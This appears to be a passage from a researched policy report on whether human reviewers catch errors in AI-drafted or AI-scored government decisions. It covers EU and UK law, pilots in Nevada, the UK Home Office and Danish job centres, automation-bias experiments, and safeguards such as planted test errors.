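The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a new regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions. Until then, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

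### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law-enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, use the same test.

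The Act also changes what happens when a decision fails the test. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, as disability benefit decisions normally would. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, but claimants have to do more to get mistakes corrected.

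The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March 2026, lists what a reviewer should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

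The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The agency should also record what the reviewer did.

Under the draft, neither designing the system nor merely entering the data counts as human involvement. This would matter for tools like Poland's profiling questionnaire, where caseworkers exercised much of their discretion by choosing the answers. That discretion would not legally count as involvement if the caseworker then let the computer decide.

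An agency could satisfy all five criteria without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. The criteria may also be hard to apply consistently. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

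### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies require. Reviewers often miss a tool's errors, and their overrides frequently make decisions worse.

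The second step of the argument is that the rules make it easier for agencies to adopt inaccurate or discriminatory tools. The promise that a person will check a tool's output legitimises the tool without fixing it. When the tool then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer who approved the decision, even though the reviewer has the least control over the tool's design.

The Dutch tax administration shows how easily an agency can claim oversight. It uses more than 100 tools to select cases and told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that people were involved in over three quarters of them. In its reply, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the regulator told the administration to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. The administration had done data-protection impact assessments for fewer than 10 percent of the tools and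 had tested very few for bias.

Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in two stages before they adopt it. First, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. Then the public would have to be able to review this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Without evidence that its reviewers would catch errors, an agency could not rely on them to make a bad tool acceptable.

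Some reviewers do catch errors, as Allegheny's screeners did when scores were too low. That counts against a general claim that oversight fails, but it fits Green's proposal quite well. Researchers measured the screeners' performance, and Green wants agencies to provide that kind of evidence in advance.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes it as a way to protect human dignity and to consider individual circumstances that an algorithm built on general patterns will miss. A claimant may reasonably want a person to listen to their explanation, even if human review does not reduce errors overall. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not justify a flawed tool, and it does not apply when the reviewer rubber-stamps the tool's output without listening to the claimant.

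The most serious difficulty is that agencies may be unable to prove that oversight works, because of the selective labels problem. Proving it should be easier for benefits than for child protection, because the file and the law often determine the right answer. Before launch, an agency could put 100 applications with known errors through its normal process. If reviewers corrected 30, the true correction rate would probably be between 20 and 40 percent. The agency would also need to test correct recommendations, to see how many reviewers wrongly changed.

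Requiring proof could also protect a bad status quo, as Loek Berkers objected when Amsterdam ended its welfare-fraud pilot. The first stage could take account of this by comparing decisions staff make with the tool to decisions staff make without it, rather than to perfect decisions. Public approval would not settle that comparison, because a majority might accept a tool whose errors fall mostly on a minority.

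## Pilots in which AI drafts or summarises the case

Some agencies now use language models to write text that officials used to write. Nevada uses them to draft rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals, Britain's Home Office uses them to summarise asylum interviews, and Danish job centres use them to write up meetings with jobseekers. Officials are supposed to check the text or read the evidence behind it, but none of these agencies has published how often officials change or reject the text.

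### Nevada's draft rulings

Anyone who disputes a decision about unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and then has 30 days to issue a written ruling. The pandemic left Nevada with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and in September 2023 the state began working with Google on an AI tool.

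The original plan was to send a transcript of the online hearing to Google's servers, where the model would produce a ruling within five minutes for an employee to check. The work had previously taken three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The model would look up state unemployment law and past appeals before writing. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that a committee would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for bias and hallucinations (made-up statements). The employee checking the ruling would either approve it or edit it and give feedback, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a legal commentary on the contract.

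The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the process as it stood in March 2026, shortly before the launch:

1. The referee holds the hearing, where all sides present evidence and testimony.
2. The model reviews everything from the hearing, including documents, and checks the related state laws and regulations.
3. It drafts a ruling.
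4. The referee checks the draft and has to sign off on it.

Referees are better placed to correct a machine than many of the officials described so far, because they have heard the witnesses themselves. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, made this point to Route Fifty. But he also said that referees would need to do less legal research, since the model would find the right provision and they would only have to verify it. Referees can fairly easily check that a cited law exists and fits the case, but to notice that the model has overlooked a more relevant one, they would have to do the research that the tool is meant to save.

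### Whether Nevada's referees have time to check

Nevada reported impressive results before the tool was in general use. Stanfield told Route Fifty in May 2025 that work that used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes", and that the backlog was nearly gone. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment agency's entry for an award, claims that turnaround time fell by up to 75 percent. Yet in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the agency would start using the tool in the coming weeks, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same outlet that spring, describes the tool as rolled out. The earlier figures may come from tests or a limited trial, and they are poor evidence that the tool cleared the backlog.

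Estimates of review time have also changed. In 2025 Stanfield expected the model to take two minutes and the referee another three to five. In 2026 an agency spokesperson said review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the model's five.

A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". Whether this is fair depends on the case. A simple ruling takes a referee 10 or 15 minutes to write from scratch, so a proper review would save little or no time. The large savings must come from complicated cases, which can take up to a day. Some of those hearings last five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace, the transcript would be about 40,000 words long and take well over two hours to read. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft must rely on memory for most of the hearing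 and look up only selected passages. That may be enough when the dispute depends on one or two facts, but the cases where the tool saves the most time are also those where the referee leaves the most evidence unread.

In tests on old appeals, the model sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that staff had fixed both problems, but the agency has not published how often they occurred. A referee could catch a wrong law by looking up the citation, but missing information is harder to notice because a ruling can still read well without it.

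Google's contract requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning state workers judge the model's decision correct nine times out of ten. Claimants would depend on the referees to catch the wrong decisions. The figure would be easier to interpret if the agency also reported how often two referees agree on the same appeal. If they agree 90 percent of the time, the model agrees with referees about as often as they agree with each other.

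State legislator Skip Daly doubted that the tool would save time if people still had to review its work, and predicted that they would come to rely on it: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Dina Neal, another legislator, objected that the state does not ask claimants for consent. According to the column, claimants also cannot opt out. Junggab Son, a computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents, considered the platform secure but worried that reviewers would trust the model too much.

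Nevada's system should provide the evidence to settle this, since every appeal produces both a draft and a final ruling. No public figures show how many rulings referees have edited, how many outcomes they have reversed, or how long they spend on each ruling.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office has published much more about its pilots. It uses two tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, a chat-based search tool, answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country using the department's own policy notes. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that wants the department to suspend the tools. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

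A caseworker can use the search tool to prepare for the interview. After the interview, the other tool summarises the transcript, and the caseworker reads the summary to get an overview of the claim. The caseworker then uses the search tool again while writing the decision, but has to open the full policy note instead of relying on the tool's answer. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that caseworkers must also read all the evidence before deciding a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) states that they do not have to check the AI's text against its source. A caseworker could therefore follow the rules and read both the summary and the transcript without comparing them.

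The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
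| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Lacked confidence in it | 23% "not fully confident" | 5% not confident |

The survey percentages represent very few people. The 23 percent who were not fully confident in the summaries were six caseworkers, and the 5 percent who distrusted the search tool were two. Caseworkers recorded their own times. The offices took part because they were available, so they may not have been typical.

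The 23 minutes were a saving of 32 percent, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. If caseworkers still read the whole transcript, it is unclear where the saving came from. The summary may have reminded them of a case they already knew, so they did not have to reread it, and users did describe it as a refresher. Or they may have skimmed the transcript. The Home Office did not measure which of these happened.

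Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Without them, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, and is more tempted to take the sentence on trust. Only 42 percent of respondents thought the summary contained the right amount of information.

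Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did, and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that about the same share met its standards whether or not caseworkers had used the summaries. It concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

That conclusion holds at most for summaries that specialists have already screened. The pilot kept the known bad summaries away from caseworkers, so it could not test whether caseworkers would have noticed the errors. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions in the sample. None of the 11 users interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but, like Snow's interviewees, they could not report what they had failed to notice.

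### Errors after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. Norris told Parliament that monitoring of the summaries was still "being set out" on the day they went live. Specialists no longer screen each summary before a caseworker reads it.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that a sample of 203 summaries was assessed between April and July 2026. At the first stage, 22 percent failed, which *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) gives as 45 summaries. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed.

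The relationship between the two stages is unclear. The second included more summaries than had failed the first, so it was not just a recheck of the failures. The second-stage failures alone make up 15 percent of the whole sample. Either figure is well above the pilot's 9 percent, but the Home Office has not explained what counts as a failure, and specialists may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot.

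Open Rights Group also complains that the specialists checked only 203 cases, about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000. If the department chose them at random, 203 cases are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The complaint is much stronger against the sample as a safeguard, because if 15 to 22 percent of the 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers received between 10,000 and 15,500 faulty summaries and specialists found at most a few dozen.

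A faulty summary does no harm if the caseworker reads the transcript carefully and decides on that basis. The Home Office relies on this defence. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the department's statement to WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. The department's routine quality checks also cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of a claim. But the department has published nothing on whether decisions repeat mistakes from the summaries, so the defence remains untested.

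Applicants would often be the best people to spot a mistake, but they have no opportunity to do so. In another answer, Norris confirmed that the Home Office does not tell applicants which tools it uses on their cases. Illingworth points out that applicants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. If the summary leaves out the reason a woman fears her brother, she cannot point out the omission.

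The search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did at first. In April 2026 Norris said specialists were still testing it, but another minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, but this catches only the errors they notice and take the time to report.

There is no sign yet that the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain these changes, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions. Saving an hour per case could make little difference to applicants who spend most of their wait in a queue.

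In October 2026 the border and immigration inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools. A year earlier, the inspector had found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool varied. The Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### Notes of meetings in Danish job centres

Danish municipalities have mostly started with a less ambitious use of AI, producing written records of conversations. *Evalueringen af signaturprojekterne 2024*, an evaluation of publicly funded AI projects by the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), helps explain why, as it found that the six projects that reached daily use were in legally simpler areas and did not support decisions about citizens' rights.

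Job centres have had a clearer legal basis since an employment reform in April 2025 allowed AI to support their casework. KL's *AI-understøttet dokumentation* (2026), a brochure from the association of Danish municipalities, describes how Roskilde uses a tool called RoboRef:

1. The tool listens to the meeting between the caseworker and the jobseeker and transcribes it.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a summary and a note for the case file.
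3. The caseworker checks the note, finishes it and files it.

KL expects such tools to save time, make notes more uniform and let caseworkers pay more attention to the person in front of them. The caseworker attends the meeting and reads the note soon afterwards, so is well placed to catch mistakes. But the brochure gives no figures for the time saved, the errors found or the changes caseworkers make.

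KL also argues that notes based on the whole conversation are more objective and so give jobseekers better legal protection. This is true if the caseworker would have forgotten or distorted something. But any summary leaves things out, and caseworkers sometimes do so deliberately. The caseworkers Petersen and colleagues studied kept labels such as "heavy" out of the file to avoid harming clients later. A model has no access to a caseworker's reasons for omitting a remark about a client's drinking, so it may include the remark, and a caseworker in a hurry may not remove it.

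Models can also add information. Copenhagen tested an AI assistant that wrote invitations to meetings about reports of concern for a child. According to KL, it sometimes added information or concerns that were not in the original report. The city tested the assistant on invented cases because it could not use real ones, and concluded that it needed clear procedures for checking the text. In a real case, an added concern could leave parents preparing to answer an allegation that nobody had made.

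In a Dutch pilot at WerkSaam West-Friesland, which helps people return to work, the AI tool suggests extra questions during the interview as well as writing the report. Gemeente.nu's *Pilots met generatieve AI leveren inzichten op voor alle gemeenten* describes the aim as improving the service. But if the suggestions steer the conversation away from someone's health, the report may be accurate and still omit an important fact, and checking the report cannot solve that problem.

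In 2025, Amersfoort began piloting a tool that turns recorded intake interviews for social support and youth care into reports, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reporting assistant intake Wmo/Jugdwet* (2025). Advice published by Gemeente Amersfoort (2025) warns that staff might press residents to agree to the recording, perhaps unintentionally, because the tool saves them time. Residents may find it hard to refuse when they need help from the person asking.

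Results from Denmark may come later. KL is coordinating an 18-month programme in 2026 and 2027 in which experienced municipalities each help five to seven others adopt the tools. Participants receive funding and must record a baseline and document their results.

### What the missing figures leave unknown

The agencies would have to measure different things to find out whether their reviewers correct the AI. Nevada could compare each draft with the final ruling and separate changes of wording from changes to the facts, the law or the outcome. Danish job centres could compare drafted and final notes in the same way. They could also have a second person check a sample against the recordings, since a reviewer may leave a note unchanged because it is accurate or because they did not read it.

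The Home Office cannot measure review this way because caseworkers use the summaries without editing them. But its specialists have marked at least 45 summaries as failures, and it could check how many of the decisions in those cases repeated the mistake. The sample would be too small to give a precise rate, but it would provide the first public evidence of whether caseworkers notice when a summary is wrong.

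## Reviewing a score and reviewing a drafted decision

Most research on how officials use algorithms is about scores, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to drafted decisions. Catching a mistake in a draft is a different task from catching one in a score, because the draft already sets out the facts, reasons and outcome.

### One claim, reviewed two ways

Suppose Ana Novak quits her bakery job because a mixer is missing its safety guard, and claims unemployment benefit. In this invented example, people who quit get the benefit only if they had good cause and claimed within 28 days. Unsafe equipment is good cause if the worker reported it and gave the employer a reasonable chance to fix it. Novak left on 14 March and claimed 25 days later, on 8 April. Page 31 of her 40-page file is a scanned email in which she told her manager about the guard two weeks before leaving, so she should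 get the benefit.

An official who receives only a score, such as an 85 percent chance that the claim is invalid, might spend an hour on the case: 25 minutes reading the file, 10 looking up the rule and deciding, and 25 writing the reasons. The score may make her suspicious of Novak, but it contains no dates or arguments for her to copy. She has to find the leaving date herself, and if she reads the whole file she will come across the email. She could still misread the date, skip a page or misremember the rule.

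Now suppose she receives a finished refusal instead, containing one of these mistakes.

| Mistake in the draft | How she could catch it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the leaving date as 4 March, so the claim looks late | Compare every date and amount with the file | 5 |
| It leaves out the email | Read the whole file for anything relevant that the draft omits | 25 |
| It cites the right section of the law but claims that Novak had to exhaust every complaint procedure first | Open the law, work out the real test and apply it | 8 |

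Reading the draft takes another 4 minutes, so a full check takes 42 minutes and saves 18 minutes. The caseworker is spared most of the writing but still has to do nearly all of the reading.

If the agency has promised to cut the hour per case by 75 percent, the caseworker has 15 minutes. Reading the draft takes four of them. In the remaining 11, she can check the dates and start on the law, or she can read about 18 pages of the file, not enough to reach page 31. If she has five minutes per case, she can read the draft and check one date.

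These minutes are invented, but real reviewers face similar time pressure. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The files average about 55 pages.

The omitted email is the hardest mistake to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also reports that omissions may be particularly difficult to spot. The misapplied rule is hard to catch because it reads like ordinary legal prose. Fluent writing may make people more trusting, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A simpler explanation with better support is that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*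 reports.

### What wrong advice does to people who know the subject

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53 and 100 percent.

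The control group answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76 percent right, and even those with the least accurate got 57 percent. These averages don't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong, so the table covers the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

| Share of answers correct | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
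|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium questions | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard questions | 13% | 22% | 68% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where caseworkers usually knew the answer. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time.

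Caseworkers would probably check suggestions better at work than they did in the experiment. The researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, and the suggestions had no citations, so a caseworker who doubted one had only memory to rely on. An official with Novak's file could look up the law. But the caseworkers had an advantage over that official, because each question summarised the client's circumstances and there was no missing email to find.

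Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

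If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Some of that drop may come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice (automation bias), because the comparison group received correct recommendations. A third group with no recommendations would have separated these two effects.

This effect can occur without drafted text. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw only a suggested category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers. None of these experiments gave one group a score and another a draft for the same cases, so they do not show that people defer more to drafts than to scores. The stronger reason to expect reviewers to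 miss more errors in drafts is the time it takes to check them.

### When the draft shows its evidence

The best case for AI assistance comes from the court in Los Angeles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that uses GPT-4.1 to assess whether a debt-collection case meets each legal requirement. The model writes its recommendation only after a separate program confirms that the quotations and tables it extracted appear in the case file. The reviewer sees the recommendation with the quoted passages and can open the page each passage came from.

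In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. On average, those with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 12.8 seconds (26 percent) less on each one. Each case had seven requirements, so they saved about a minute and a half per case.

The table shows how they did on the five requirements that some cases failed. The counts are calculated from the study's percentages and are approximate.

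| Requirement | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with AI | False alarms alone | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
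| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students caught somewhat more defects with the assistant, but six of the eight extra defects concerned a single requirement. They also accepted some of its wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right, though they caught most of its mistakes.

This result is much better than Gosciak and colleagues', and the design helps explain it. The students could check a quotation in seconds, and they knew from the list of requirements what to look for. Such a list also partly solves the problem of omissions. Suppose Novak's official had to answer "Did the worker report the danger?" If the draft left out the email, the answer would be blank or wrong, and either would give her a reason to search.

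The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff spend. Staff have more experience but still miss defects. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, and the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Benefits agencies also make many mistakes without AI. Under a federal measure that includes procedural faults, 44 percent of food-stamp denials were incorrect, so a draft with some errors could still improve on the existing process.

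Showing reviewers the evidence may help them more than summarising it. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Some caseworkers already have tools that show them evidence. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) describes a chatbot whose citations come directly from approved documents, unaltered by the language model.

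However, a clearer display does not always make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an AI agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People checking the work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Citations have a similar limit, since they can support everything in a draft without showing that it left out a document.

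### What people do with drafts they can edit

In Colorado, eight officials who decide unemployment claims tried a tool that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran the trial on 200 past claims. The officials used the tool in some weeks and not in others. Members of the agency's quality team compared the results without knowing who or what had written them. The model was a small version of LLaMA 3, trained further on the agency's cases so it could run on the state's secure system.

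All eight officials called the tool useful. It saved an average of four seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality team had no clear preference for questions written with it. On complicated claims, editing used up the time that drafting had saved.

The officials did not seem to be rubber-stamping. They used 22 percent of the drafts unchanged and discarded about 1 percent, and the quality team strongly preferred the edited versions to the unedited drafts. This is good evidence that officials can improve AI-written text, but weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because the researchers did not know which drafts contained any. An official may add one useful question and still not notice that another is missing. The officials also had no backlog to clear during the trial. And a bad question does less damage than a bad decision, because the official still has to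 decide the claim.

The tool may have made the work more consistent. Two officials said it often suggested topics they would have missed. The quality team had preferred their colleagues' questions to theirs when they worked without the tool, but this difference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to show that the tool improves consistency, though consistency would be valuable when the outcome of a claim depends on who handles it. A consistent tool can also repeat the same mistake in every claim, as Rotterdam's fraud model did.

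Doctors who answer patients' messages have used AI drafts for longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and warns that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations and reports that mistakes can slow doctors down. Rejecting a poor draft means more work for a benefits official, who then has 25 minutes of writing to do, than for a doctor, who can write two lines instead.

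*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in clinical notes produced by speech recognition. But a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, unlike a plausible sentence that applies the wrong legal test.

The largest trial in a public institution measured output rather than errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training in using it, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6.3 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals are a limited measure of quality because they reveal only mistakes that someone notices and can afford to contest. The specific training also led judges to use the assistant less to write whole texts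 and more to improve or summarise them, so the trial provides little evidence about judges approving finished drafts.

Judges sometimes miss errors in drafts. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that two American judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors.

### When mistakes become rare

The models in these trials date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should misread fewer dates and overlook fewer documents. The chatbot that Gosciak and colleagues' partner organisation built for caseworkers answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and a current model might well do better. Reviewers would see wrong advice less often with a better model, but the finding that wrong advice misleads people would still hold, because the researchers set the error rates themselves in the food-stamp and GPT-4o experiments.

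People watching for a signal miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The table covers 1,000 drafts, with a reviewer checking 100 a week and spending 15 minutes on each. The assumed catch rate is 70 percent of mistakes when one draft in ten is wrong, but only 30 percent when one in a hundred is.

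| | 10% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts each reviewer sees per week | 10 | 1 |
| Caught | 70 | 3 |
| Sent to claimants | 30 | 7 |
| Hours of review per mistake caught | 3.6 | 83 |

Claimants are better off with the better drafts, even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching mistakes. They would be better off even if nobody reviewed the better drafts, since 10 mistakes are fewer than 30. Rare errors are therefore no reason to prefer a worse model, but they do weaken the argument that a human check makes the system safe, and they make that check very expensive for what it achieves.

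The comparison changes if the number of decisions grows. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, which leaves 50 percent more harmful approvals. Cheaper decisions could also tempt an agency to use drafts for harder claims, where mistakes are more common.

Measuring reviewers' vigilance also becomes harder when mistakes are rare. At a 10 percent error rate, rechecking 1,000 drafts would turn up about 100 mistakes, and if reviewers had caught 70 of them, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points. At a 1 percent error rate, the same recheck would turn up about 10 mistakes, and if reviewers had caught 3, that would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. To find 100 mistakes, the agency would have to recheck about 10,000 drafts, which would take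 7,000 hours at 42 minutes each.

A manager could not spot a careless reviewer from a week's work either. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 drafts will contain no errors. A perfect reviewer would then make no substantive changes, just like a colleague who approves everything unread.

The 30 percent catch rate is an assumption, and the experiments can't supply a measured rate to replace it. Doctors in the flawed group saw recommendations that were wrong half the time. Caseworkers in the food-stamp experiment followed accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often, so there was no sign that accuracy made them less careful. But they answered only 45 questions and had little chance to learn how accurate the chatbot was.

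Evidence from programming suggests that people start looking closely only when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. In earlier interviews, one user described checking the AI's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing well. A benefit decision that leaves out an email is also a silent fault, because no error appears when the official approves it.

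### Safeguards and what they cost

**Planted errors.** An agency can keep testing its reviewers after launch by mixing flawed drafts into their normal work. Adding 40 to every 1,000 real drafts would take about 10 hours of review and raise the share of wrong drafts from 1 to about 5 percent, which might also keep reviewers alert. The agency could then measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to within about 15 percentage points. It would have to stop any uncaught test draft before it reached a claimant. The planted mistakes would also have to be realistic and varied, because reviewers who are tested mostly on wrong dates will learn to check dates. Changing a date is easy, but testing for omissions requires a file with an important document and a draft that plausibly ignores it.

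**Blind second decisions.** A second official can decide a sample of claims from the file alone, without seeing the draft or the first official's decision. This is the most direct way to find documents that the draft omitted, but it is a poor way to find rare omissions. Deciding 50 of the 1,000 claims again would take about 50 hours and would probably turn up none of the seven remaining mistakes. It would also turn up disagreements between officials. In the Los Angeles study, trained annotators following the same written guidelines agreed on 88 to 97 percent of judgements about the five requirements in the table. At 90 percent agreement, the two officials would disagree on five of the 50 claims, and somebody would have to work out whether the draft had caused any of those disagreements. The sample is more useful if it concentrates on long files and refusals.

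Another AI system could do the second check more cheaply. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when AI audits human work, its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, so each can catch what the other misses. That advantage shrinks if the auditing model resembles the one that wrote the draft. The auditing model also shouldn't see the findings of earlier checks, because *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence.

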